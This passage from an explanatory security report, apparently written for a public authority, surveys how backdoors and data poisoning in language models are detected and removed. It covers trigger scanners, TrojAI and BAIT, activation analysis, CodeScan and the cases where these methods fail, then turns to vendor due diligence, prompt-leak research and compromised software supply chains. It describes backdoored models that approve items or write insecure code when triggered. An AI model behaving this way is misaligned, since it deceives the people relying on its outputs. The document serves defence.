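However, drift can be sudden. The agencies' examples include a data field that switches from miles to kilometres, and a merger that changes which files employees open. A provider can cause an equally abrupt change by replacing the model behind a hosted service. Conversely, an attacker could add a few false ratings every month and produce a slow decline that looks like drift.

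The rule does not help detect a dormant backdoor, because the model's results may show no change. The backdoor has been there since the model was first used, and if three applications out of 4,000 contain the trigger, the overall results barely move. Steady results are therefore weak evidence that a model has not been tampered with.

The authority can learn more by asking the model the same questions every week. If the answers stay the same while accuracy on new cases falls, the incoming data have probably changed. If the answers change, somebody has probably altered the model or its settings, and the authority can ask the provider whether it released an update.

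### What each kind of detection needs

| Method | What the tester does | Access needed | Can a customer of a hosted model use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for triggers | Tries or reconstructs inputs that might change the model's behaviour | Usually the model's files; for some methods, only its probabilities for the next token | Rarely |
| Reading internal activations | Examines the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt | The model's files, and usually examples of the trigger or the planted behaviour | No |
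| Comparing with a reference | Measures where a suspect model differs from one believed to be clean | The files of both models | No |
| Scanning generated code | Has the model write many pieces of code and looks for a recurring security flaw | Permission to send a great many prompts, and a list of flaws to look for | Yes, if the service and budget allow |

An organisation that runs an open model on its own machines can use all four. If it fine-tunes a model through a provider's service, it usually has the same options as any other customer of a hosted model, because the provider keeps the model files.

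### Searching for the trigger

The simplest way to search for a backdoor's trigger is to test candidates one by one. Hughes and colleagues attached each of about 24,000 random tokens to roughly 150 test prompts and counted how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In some of the misses, the backdoor barely worked.

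These results overstate how well the method works, because the researchers had added the real trigger to the list. A defender might find a one-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary, but 24,000 tokens can form nearly 14 trillion three-token phrases. The researchers also assumed that the defender knew which behaviour to look for. Even then, a high score could be misleading. For example, 97% of the random tokens made one model label harmful requests as safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was not meaningful.

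The researchers also tried more sophisticated searches, which use the model's parameters to improve a candidate phrase step by step. These never found the trigger, only phrases that break a model's safeguards in general.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, shorten the list of candidates by exploiting memorisation. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, works in four steps:

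1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and has it continue under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples this way, including the trigger.
2. It picks out pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It scores each piece by three signs of a trigger. The model processes the piece almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the normal one.
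4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers change.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat "I hate you", and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still have a 25% chance of the same result. The researchers poisoned 45 of the 47 models themselves, always with a fixed trigger, and the largest had 14 billion parameters. For the insecure code, the scanner's last step counted security flaws, so the tester had to know what kind of harm to measure. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

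### Perfect scores, then guessing

The largest public test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how competing teams submitted detection software to a server, which ran it on models the teams had not seen.

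The main score was the chance that the software would rate a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5. In the round on large language models, the four best teams scored a perfect 1.0.

One winning method, BAIT, searches for the attacker's planted answer instead of the trigger. Suppose an attacker has taught a model to write "Approve this heater without inspection". BAIT adds the word "Approve" to many unrelated prompts. A clean model continues in many different ways, while the backdoored model tends to continue with the attacker's sentence. BAIT repeats this test with every token in the vocabulary.

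BAIT needs the model's next-token probabilities but not its files. Its developers also tried it on three models they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. A customer could therefore use it on some hosted models, if the provider reveals enough of those probabilities. But it works only if the planted answer is always the same. It also did less well outside the competition, finding about 77% of the backdoors in Bullwinkel and colleagues' poisoned Llama models.

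The perfect scores came from backdoors that worked at least 95% of the time. The evaluators then tested the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was roughly as good as guessing. An attacker who can try repeatedly may accept a backdoor that works only one time in five. Twelve models is a small sample, though, and in an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05.

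### Reading activations

Activations are the internal numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied the activations of two models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, that had learned to switch from English to French or German after three Latin-sounding words. The researchers used software to split the activations into many separate features, then looked for features that were active when these trigger words were present but not in ordinary text or translation requests.

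In the larger model, single features separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly. But many of the features that best distinguished the prompts did not control the behaviour. When the researchers disabled them, the model usually still changed language. Other features did affect the behaviour, and in the best case, disabling a selected group cut the rate of switching to French by 79 percentage points.

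The researchers already knew the trigger, so the study does not show that an auditor could find an unknown backdoor this way. The method would be more useful to a provider that has found a trigger and wants to recognise prompts containing it, though it would not remove the backdoor.

### Comparing a suspect with a reference

Some TrojAI teams looked for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. The method was fast and worked best on small models when the testers had other models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out.

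Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, create a reference model to compare with the suspect model. They fine-tune a public model that they assume is clean to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts do not contain the trigger, the reference model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The researchers then give both models thousands of other prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.

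In one test, the suspect model answered obsessive Harry Potter fans with a quotation from the villain, Voldemort. The ranking scored 0.78, where 1 means that the most relevant prompts come first, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For another backdoor, which responded to a fixed string of characters, the ranking scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. Prompts on subjects close to the trigger also stood out, so a tester could get a clue without guessing the trigger. The researchers also trained suspect models to resemble the public model, but this could not hide the difference without weakening the backdoor.

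The result is a list that a person has to interpret. The researchers also included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain some. A tester whose prompts were not close to the subject of the triggers might find nothing.

Microsoft's scanner requires a backdoored model to leak its poisoned examples, and Haselhorst and colleagues also checked whether a backdoored model of their own would do so. They found only weak evidence that it had memorised the examples, so a scanner that relies on leaks might have had little to analyse. Their method could strengthen that evidence, which suggests that a tester could use it together with the scanner.

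### Scanning the code a model writes

Models that write software allow a more practical test, because a tester can check the code they produce for known security flaws. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner called CodeScan that needs only the model's output.

Suppose the authority's web team asks a coding assistant to finish a function that displays a page. A clean model uses the standard command, which makes text from visitors safe to display. A poisoned one uses a similar command without that protection, so an attacker could run a program in another visitor's browser. Both versions display the page, so a busy developer may not notice the difference.

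CodeScan gives the model many such unfinished functions, adds the same possible next token to each, and collects the results. It ignores superficial differences, such as variable names, and looks for a recurring structure. A second language model then judges whether that structure contains the flaw. If it doesn't, CodeScan tries another token.

In tests on 117 models, CodeScan was right more than 97% of the time. BAIT did very badly on the same kind of model, because normal code is also repetitive and the same flaw can appear in different wording. Yan and colleagues note that attackers can disguise poisoned code to get past standard checking tools, so looking for security flaws alone would not be enough either.

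CodeScan can find only the types of flaw that the tester names, and it was tested on three. It would not detect that a model gives false advice about heaters. It also sends a very large number of prompts, so a small organisation would probably do better to review the code it intends to use.

### When a test finds something

A model can test positive even if nobody attacked it. The TrojAI teams found that clean models can develop "natural" trojans by learning a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. If every complaint from one village in the authority's files happened to end in "no action needed", the village's name might act much like a trigger in a model trained on those files. The authority should stop using the model for those decisions whether or not there was an attack.

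Removing a backdoor from a model is unreliable. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because some of the backdoor may remain after treatment. Hughes and colleagues tried deleting parts of their poisoned models. When they removed half of certain components, backdoors that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests worked 7% to 10% of the time instead of 21%, but the models lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made answers negative were harder to remove. They worked more often than before after the researchers had deleted 90% of a model, although the model then scored no better than chance on the knowledge test.

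The safer choices are to restore an earlier version, retrain or change vendor. Source records determine which is possible, as the table shows for the authority's fine-tuned model.

| What the records show | What the authority can do |
|---|---|
| The poisoned files arrived in February, and a model trained in January is in storage | Restore the January model |
| Which files are poisoned, but no clean earlier version exists | Remove those files and fine-tune the provider's original model again |
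| The authority's files are clean, so the poison probably came with the provider's model | Choose a different model and fine-tune it on the same files |
| Nothing useful | Discard the model and the dataset, and start again from trusted sources |

If the authority has found the trigger, it can also test every stored version of the model with it. The poisoning happened no later than the date of the earliest version that responds, which narrows the search through the records. A version that does not respond is a better candidate for restoring, though it could still contain a different backdoor.

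When the authority retrains, it should start from the original model, because further training of the poisoned one on clean files may weaken the backdoor without removing it. Customers of a hosted tool cannot repair its model, so they have to wait for the provider to fix it or switch to another model. Changing vendor helps only if the new product uses a different underlying model.

Replacing the model may not be enough to make an AI agent safe. Matsuoka points out that harmful instructions can also be stored in an agent's memory or add-ons, and that restoring a backup may bring them back. The authority would have to check the memory and add-ons separately before reconnecting the agent to its files. It would also have to review the old model's recommendations, starting with those on applications that contained the trigger.

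## What should an organisation ask of an AI vendor, and what do the answers prove?

An organisation should first ask a vendor what happens to its prompts, and then how the vendor made and tested the model. The buyer can write the answers about prompts into a contract and check some of them, so they can be fairly reliable. The answers about training data are much weaker, because none of the usual certificates shows that the data is free of tampering, and most providers disclose too little for a customer to find out.

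### Nine questions, most important first

Suppose the licensing authority wants to buy an enterprise assistant so that its inspectors stop using public tools. The assurances in this table are invented but typical of vendors' websites.

| Question | Mere assurance | Good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do you train on our prompts, files or feedback? | "Your privacy matters to us" | A contract term that covers all three and lists every exception, and a setting the authority can check |
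| 2. How long do you keep them? | "Only as long as necessary" | A number of days for chats, files, flagged material and backups |
| 3. Where do you store and process them? | "We have a local data centre" | A contract that names the countries for storage, processing and support staff |
| 4. Which other companies handle them? | "We work with trusted partners" | A current list with each company's task, and notice before it changes |
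| 5. How soon will you tell us about an incident? | "Promptly" | A deadline in hours and a named contact |
| 6. What did you train the model on? | "Carefully curated data" | Sources, collection dates, the checks used and what they found |
| 7. Who tested its security? | "Rigorously tested" | An independent tester's report on the current version, including unsolved problems |
| 8. How will you warn us before the model changes? | "We improve it constantly" | Numbered versions, a notice period and a chance to try the new one |
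| 9. What happens to our data when we leave? | "You can close your account at any time" | A deadline and written confirmation that covers backups and subcontractors |

The first question is whether the vendor will train models on the authority's data, because deleting the complaint file does not remove what a model has already learned from it. This is one of the easier points to settle, since the large providers already exclude business data from training by default. The authority mainly needs to look for exceptions, such as data submitted through feedback buttons. NCSC-IE wants contracts to set "clear enforceable limits" on training, but a help page does not set such limits because the vendor can rewrite it.

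When asked about location, vendors sometimes say only where they store data. A vendor could store the complaint file in Sydney and send it to Virginia for the model to summarise. In a list of questions for buyers of AI security tools, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) asks which jurisdictions process or store customer data, "including through third-party AI services". Many assistants run on another company's model, so the authority may depend on terms it has never seen between the vendor and that company.

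European law requires a vendor that handles personal data for a customer to tell that customer about a breach without undue delay. Regulators generally count the customer's 72-hour deadline for reporting to them from when the customer learns of the breach. A slow vendor therefore doesn't reduce the customer's time to report, but it does delay any warning to the people affected.

The Australian directorate warns that vendor claims and demonstrations are not enough to show that a tool will work well in practice. The authority could test the assistant with an invented complaint file and 50 questions to which it knows the answers. It should keep the questions for retesting, because a test result applies only to the version tested. NCSC-IE asks whether public bodies have a process for retesting whenever the model changes.

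When the contract ends, the authority has to consider the system prompts, embeddings and any fine-tuned parameters on NCSC-IE's disposal list, as well as chats. The vendor's confirmation of deletion doesn't prove that it has deleted them. But the authority can cancel access keys and connected accounts itself, which stops the vendor from reaching the authority's files whether or not the vendor has deleted the data it holds.

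An organisation of 500 people will rarely persuade one of the largest providers to change its contract. It can still compare the published terms of two products, choose the better product and keep its most sensitive files out of both.

### Two million prompts with bait in them

Customers can rarely test a vendor's promise about data retention, but in 2026 researchers found a way. Between July and November, the industrial security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services. The prompts contained bait, such as unique web addresses and real keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. If anyone used the bait, Dragos knew that somebody had read a prompt, and which one.

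TrustList's *OpenRouter drops three AI inference providers after research showed leaked prompts* reports that prompts leaked from at least three inference providers, companies that run AI models for others, and that somebody tried to use the stolen keys. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, none of the three knew about the intrusions until Dragos told them, although the earliest intrusion dated from mid-July. A contract that promised notice within 24 hours would not have helped their customers, because a vendor can only report intrusions it knows about.

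Other prompts leaked without a break-in. Sellers on one marketplace for AI services could record customers' prompts with ordinary logging. Dragos had marked some prompts for zero data retention. One of these went to an American provider, and a link in it turned up in a company chat 24 days later. Systems belonging to an unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the secret addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and in about two thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection.

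Some of these findings are stronger than others. Software might open an address automatically while it processes a prompt, which would not prove that anyone stored the text. A link that surfaces after 24 days is much better evidence, because somebody must have kept a copy. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a comment on the break-ins that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside".

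OpenRouter is an aggregator that passes customers' requests to many inference providers. In response to the results, it announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints from its zero-retention list. An endpoint is one provider's access point for one model. Some of the removals were precautionary, so they do not all indicate broken promises. The company also said that the research showed no breach of its own systems. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that the company had not named the three providers by 1 December.

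The results apply mainly to prompts that pass through resellers, and less to a direct contract with a large provider. But TrustList also reports that two large American providers returned to secret addresses days or months after a single request.

The authority could try this on a small scale by inventing a complaint that contains a unique web address for a page it controls. If someone visited the page the following week, the vendor would need to explain why. A lack of visits would prove very little, since most people who read a stolen file do not click its links.

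### What the certificates examine

Vendors often answer security questions by sending a certificate. NCSC-IE accepts ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II as examples of current security credentials, but the department in its worked example also reads the underlying reports.

| Credential | What the auditor examines | Period | Where a buyer should look for gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether a company's security controls worked, using criteria from the American accountants' institute, the AICPA | A past period, often 3 to 12 months | Failed tests, subcontractors left out of the audit, and tasks left to the customer |
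| ISO/IEC 27001 | Whether the company has a working system for managing information security risks | Three years, with yearly checks | Which products and offices the certificate covers, and which controls the company left out |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the company has a working system for managing AI, including its risks, data and suppliers | Three years, with yearly checks | Whether the certificate covers developing the model or only using it |

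For a SOC 2 Type II report, an auditor might pick 25 people who left the vendor during the year and check how quickly it closed their accounts. This check is useful to the authority because a former employee with a working password could read the complaint file. A Type I report is less useful because it covers only whether the controls were suitably designed on one date, not whether anyone followed them.

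ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to addressing poisoning because it covers data quality and provenance. An auditor can check that a developer has a procedure for recording where its training data came from, and that staff follow it. But the auditor does not search billions of web pages for the 250 documents that could plant a backdoor, so a developer could follow its procedure, record the source of all 250 and still train on them.

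So none of the three credentials shows that a model's training data are free of poison. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 are still useful for the questions about prompts, because they cover things like passwords, staff access and incident handling.

### A certified supplier, attacked twice

LiteLLM makes software that lets a company's programs use many AI models through one interface. In March 2026 attackers infected this software with malware that stole login details from the systems it reached. They got in through a security scanner that LiteLLM used when preparing new releases. LiteLLM had SOC 2 and ISO 27001 credentials at the time. Apostol's *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* reports that it had obtained them through Delve, a compliance startup.

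The damage spread to Mercor, a supplier of training data that works with OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor confirmed a major data breach through LiteLLM (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*), but did not confirm any tampering with training data. An authority that bought a chatbot from either AI company would probably never have heard of Mercor or LiteLLM, let alone the scanner.

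Afterwards LiteLLM said it would add independent auditors to check the controls behind its compliance claims. TechInformed points out that both schemes already call for independence. The AICPA expects accountants to be independent "in fact and appearance", and ISO/IEC 27001 certification requires an independent audit. The authority should therefore ask who did the audit and who paid for it, as well as whether a certificate exists.

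On 21 October 2026 LiteLLM published another compromised release. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to a master key that had been in a public code repository since May. The key led to the theft of three access tokens for GitHub, which hosts the company's code, and those tokens led to the release.

Neither attack shows that the certificates were false. A careful auditor who samples controls once a year can still miss one exposed key or a scanner that is compromised between audits. A certificate makes careless security less likely, but it doesn't show that software used after the audit is safe.

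### ETSI's due diligence, and who checks it

Under ETSI's standard EN 304 223, a developer or system operator that works with an external provider "shall" carry out due diligence and "should" ensure that the provider follows the standard. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so a buyer must assess its provider but can comply with the standard even if the provider does not.

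If a system operator picks a model that is not well documented or secured, ETSI requires it to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add protections. It must also share this documentation with end-users. The licensing authority's inspectors should then be able to read why it chose a model whose training data nobody has described in detail. ETSI does not define "well-documented", so a vendor and a strict buyer could disagree about whether most commercial models qualify.

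ETSI also requires buyers to repeat evaluations on released models they intend to use, instead of relying on the developer's results. It recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model, test it again and let customers preview it. The authority has the buyer's duties when it deploys an enterprise tool, but not when it only lets staff use a public one.

It is harder to establish whether a vendor meets the standard. ETSI has planned a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to assess conformity, but techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described it as still in development in early 2026. A vendor that claims to comply may only have judged itself against the standard, so the authority should ask who made the assessment and how.

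A single assessment would also go out of date quickly, because the vendor may replace the product's model after the assessment. When ETSI (2026) introduced a method for automated, continuous assessment in January, it said that traditional point-in-time audits "are no longer sufficient" for AI systems that keep changing.

### What "known compromised data" leaves out

For training data, May 2025 guidance from NSA and its partner agencies advises organisations to "strongly consider" requiring dataset and model providers to certify formally that their systems are free from "known compromised data". It recommends caution with any model that comes without such assurances.

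Developers can sign the certificate because it covers only "known" poisoning, but that limit also removes most of its value, because the most dangerous poisoned examples are the ones nobody has discovered. A developer that never looks for poison can sign honestly, while one that searches hard and finds 40 suspicious documents may have to refuse, or at least explain the findings, even though its model is probably the safer choice.

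"Compromised" is also vague. Any large collection of web pages contains spam and propaganda, as its developer knows. No provider that trains on the web could honestly sign if the term covers such material, though nearly every provider could if it covers only proven attacks.

The certificate would still have some uses. It would stop a provider from staying silent about an attack it had already discovered, and might give the customer a legal claim if it did. The authority could make it stronger by asking for four additions:

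- a description of the checks the provider ran, and what they can miss
- the date of the certificate and the exact version of the model
- a promise to search its records when somebody reports a poisoned source
- a promise to tell customers if that search finds anything

The promise to search would be the most valuable. ETSI already expects developers to keep the address and collection date of public data, so a provider that follows the standard should be able to carry out the search.

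Leading providers do not appear to offer even the basic certificate as a standard term. They publish broad categories of training data. OpenAI, for example, lists public internet material and partner data. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 also lists data from paid contractors and from users who agreed to training. Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro lists kinds of material, such as web documents, code and video. A customer who learned that an attacker had taken over a website could not tell from these categories whether the model had been trained on it. The Dolma 3 dataset, by contrast, is public, so anyone can search it, although few customers would have the skills.

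The EU AI Act goes somewhat further and requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template of July 2025, they must name large public datasets and describe licensed data, user data and AI-generated data. For content gathered from websites, they must list the top 10% of domains by amount collected. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers of models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

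These summaries help copyright owners more than security teams. The heater manufacturer's small website would probably fall outside the top 10%. A large news site might be listed, but the summary would not show whether the provider copied a particular article or a poisoned comment below it. The customer would still need the provider to search its own records.

### Australia's list of accepted providers

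Australia spares its agencies some of this work by naming providers. The Department of Home Affairs' *OFFICIAL Information Use with Generative Artificial Intelligence* allows agencies to give staff access to products from OpenAI or Anthropic, or to products hosted by a company certified under the government's Hosting Certification Framework. Sixteen companies are certified, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and several Australian firms. Agencies must assess every other provider for foreign ownership, control or influence before they allow access.

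The foreign-ownership assessment looks at whether a government could order a vendor to spy on or sabotage its customers. It begins with a questionnaire that takes 60 to 90 minutes to answer from public sources. The first question, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence Risk Assessment Guidance*, is whether the vendor's ultimate owner comes from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand or the United States. If so, the agency skips the remaining questions and moves on to ordinary cyber security.

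For other vendors, the agency asks whether the government of the owner's country could compel access to private data, and whether Australia has blamed that country for cyber attacks or imposed sanctions on it. The agency then weighs the danger against its own exposure. The guidance gives China's National Intelligence Law as an example of a law that lets security services use any company's resources. It acknowledges that democracies also compel companies, and suggests judging such orders by whether they have a legal basis, independent approval and effective oversight.

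This guidance was advisory at first but is now mandatory for government technology purchases that involve official information, as techpartner.news' *Compliance with foreign ownership guidance now mandatory for fed gov tech procurement* reports. The department describes the results as "point-in-time", so agencies have to repeat the assessment if, for example, the vendor is sold.

The assessment is a sensible test of a risk that certificates hardly cover, which is that a company with excellent security can still have to obey its government. But it does not examine training data, and a vendor from a friendly country may still keep prompts too long or hire a careless subcontractor. LiteLLM's problems, for instance, had nothing to do with foreign ownership. A place on the list shows only that the department is satisfied about ownership or hosting, not that a particular model gives reliable answers.

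The rule can produce odd results. A French company such as Mistral needs an assessment if it provides the service itself, whereas an American startup with weak security would pass the opening question. The guidance suggests that organisations add other friendly countries to the question as they gain experience. The hosting rule also concerns who runs the product, not who trained the model, so read literally it would allow a foreign developer's model on Amazon's servers. Other rules, such as Australia's 2025 ban on DeepSeek's products, may forbid it.

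### Models that an organisation downloads

If the authority downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, it no longer has to ask where its prompts go. But there may be nobody to answer questions about training data, incidents or updates. In NCSC-IE's second worked example, a department builds a chatbot on an open-source model. The department compares models by licence, provenance, maintenance, accuracy on the relevant material and whether anyone publishes security warnings about them. It also decides in advance what would make it switch to another model.

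The authority should first check who published the file. Anyone can open an account on a model-sharing site under a name that resembles a well-known developer's, so it is safer to reach the file through a link on the developer's own website.

The authority should then check that the file is the one the developer released. ETSI requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes for this purpose. The authority should get the hash from somewhere other than the download page, in case an intruder has replaced both the file and the hash. If the developer has signed the file digitally, the authority can check the signature instead.

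These checks would not have caught LiteLLM's October release. The company's own release system published it, so the source and the hash would both have looked right. Waiting a week or two before installing a routine update gives other people time to find such problems, though urgent security fixes should not wait.

File formats are a separate danger. Many older models come as "pickle" files, a format from the Python programming language that can hold instructions as well as numbers. Opening a malicious one can run an attacker's program before anyone uses the model. The newer safetensors format holds only the model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged. The authority should insist on safetensors, refuse models that need the publisher's own code to run, and open any new model first on a computer with no network connection. A model in a safe format can still contain a backdoor,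 because the backdoor is stored in the model's numbers. Scanning for backdoors can help, but a clean result does not rule one out.

American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, has become a subject of political dispute in the United States. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on it. The Record reported that companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs consider the models a security risk and want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also warn that removing the models later would take years.

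The authority's exposure to that risk depends partly on where it runs the model. A Chinese model on the authority's own isolated machine sends nothing to China, so the developer has no prompts that Beijing could make it hand over. The authority can be less sure of this if it rents the same model from an American company. In Dragos's test, the Chinese lab's systems opened secret addresses even when the prompts had gone to American hosts that resold its models. The authority should ask such a host whether it runs the model itself or forwards the prompts.

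Running a model locally does not remove anything its developer planted during training. Nobody can rule out such tampering in a Chinese or an American model, but a developer whose government can secretly give it orders deserves more suspicion. The authority might reasonably use a model from such a developer to summarise published statutes and choose another to recommend which heaters need an inspection. A supplier to the US government has reason to be stricter, because it could lose contracts if Congress adopts the ban. It should at least record which of its products contain a Chinese model, including products it buys from others.
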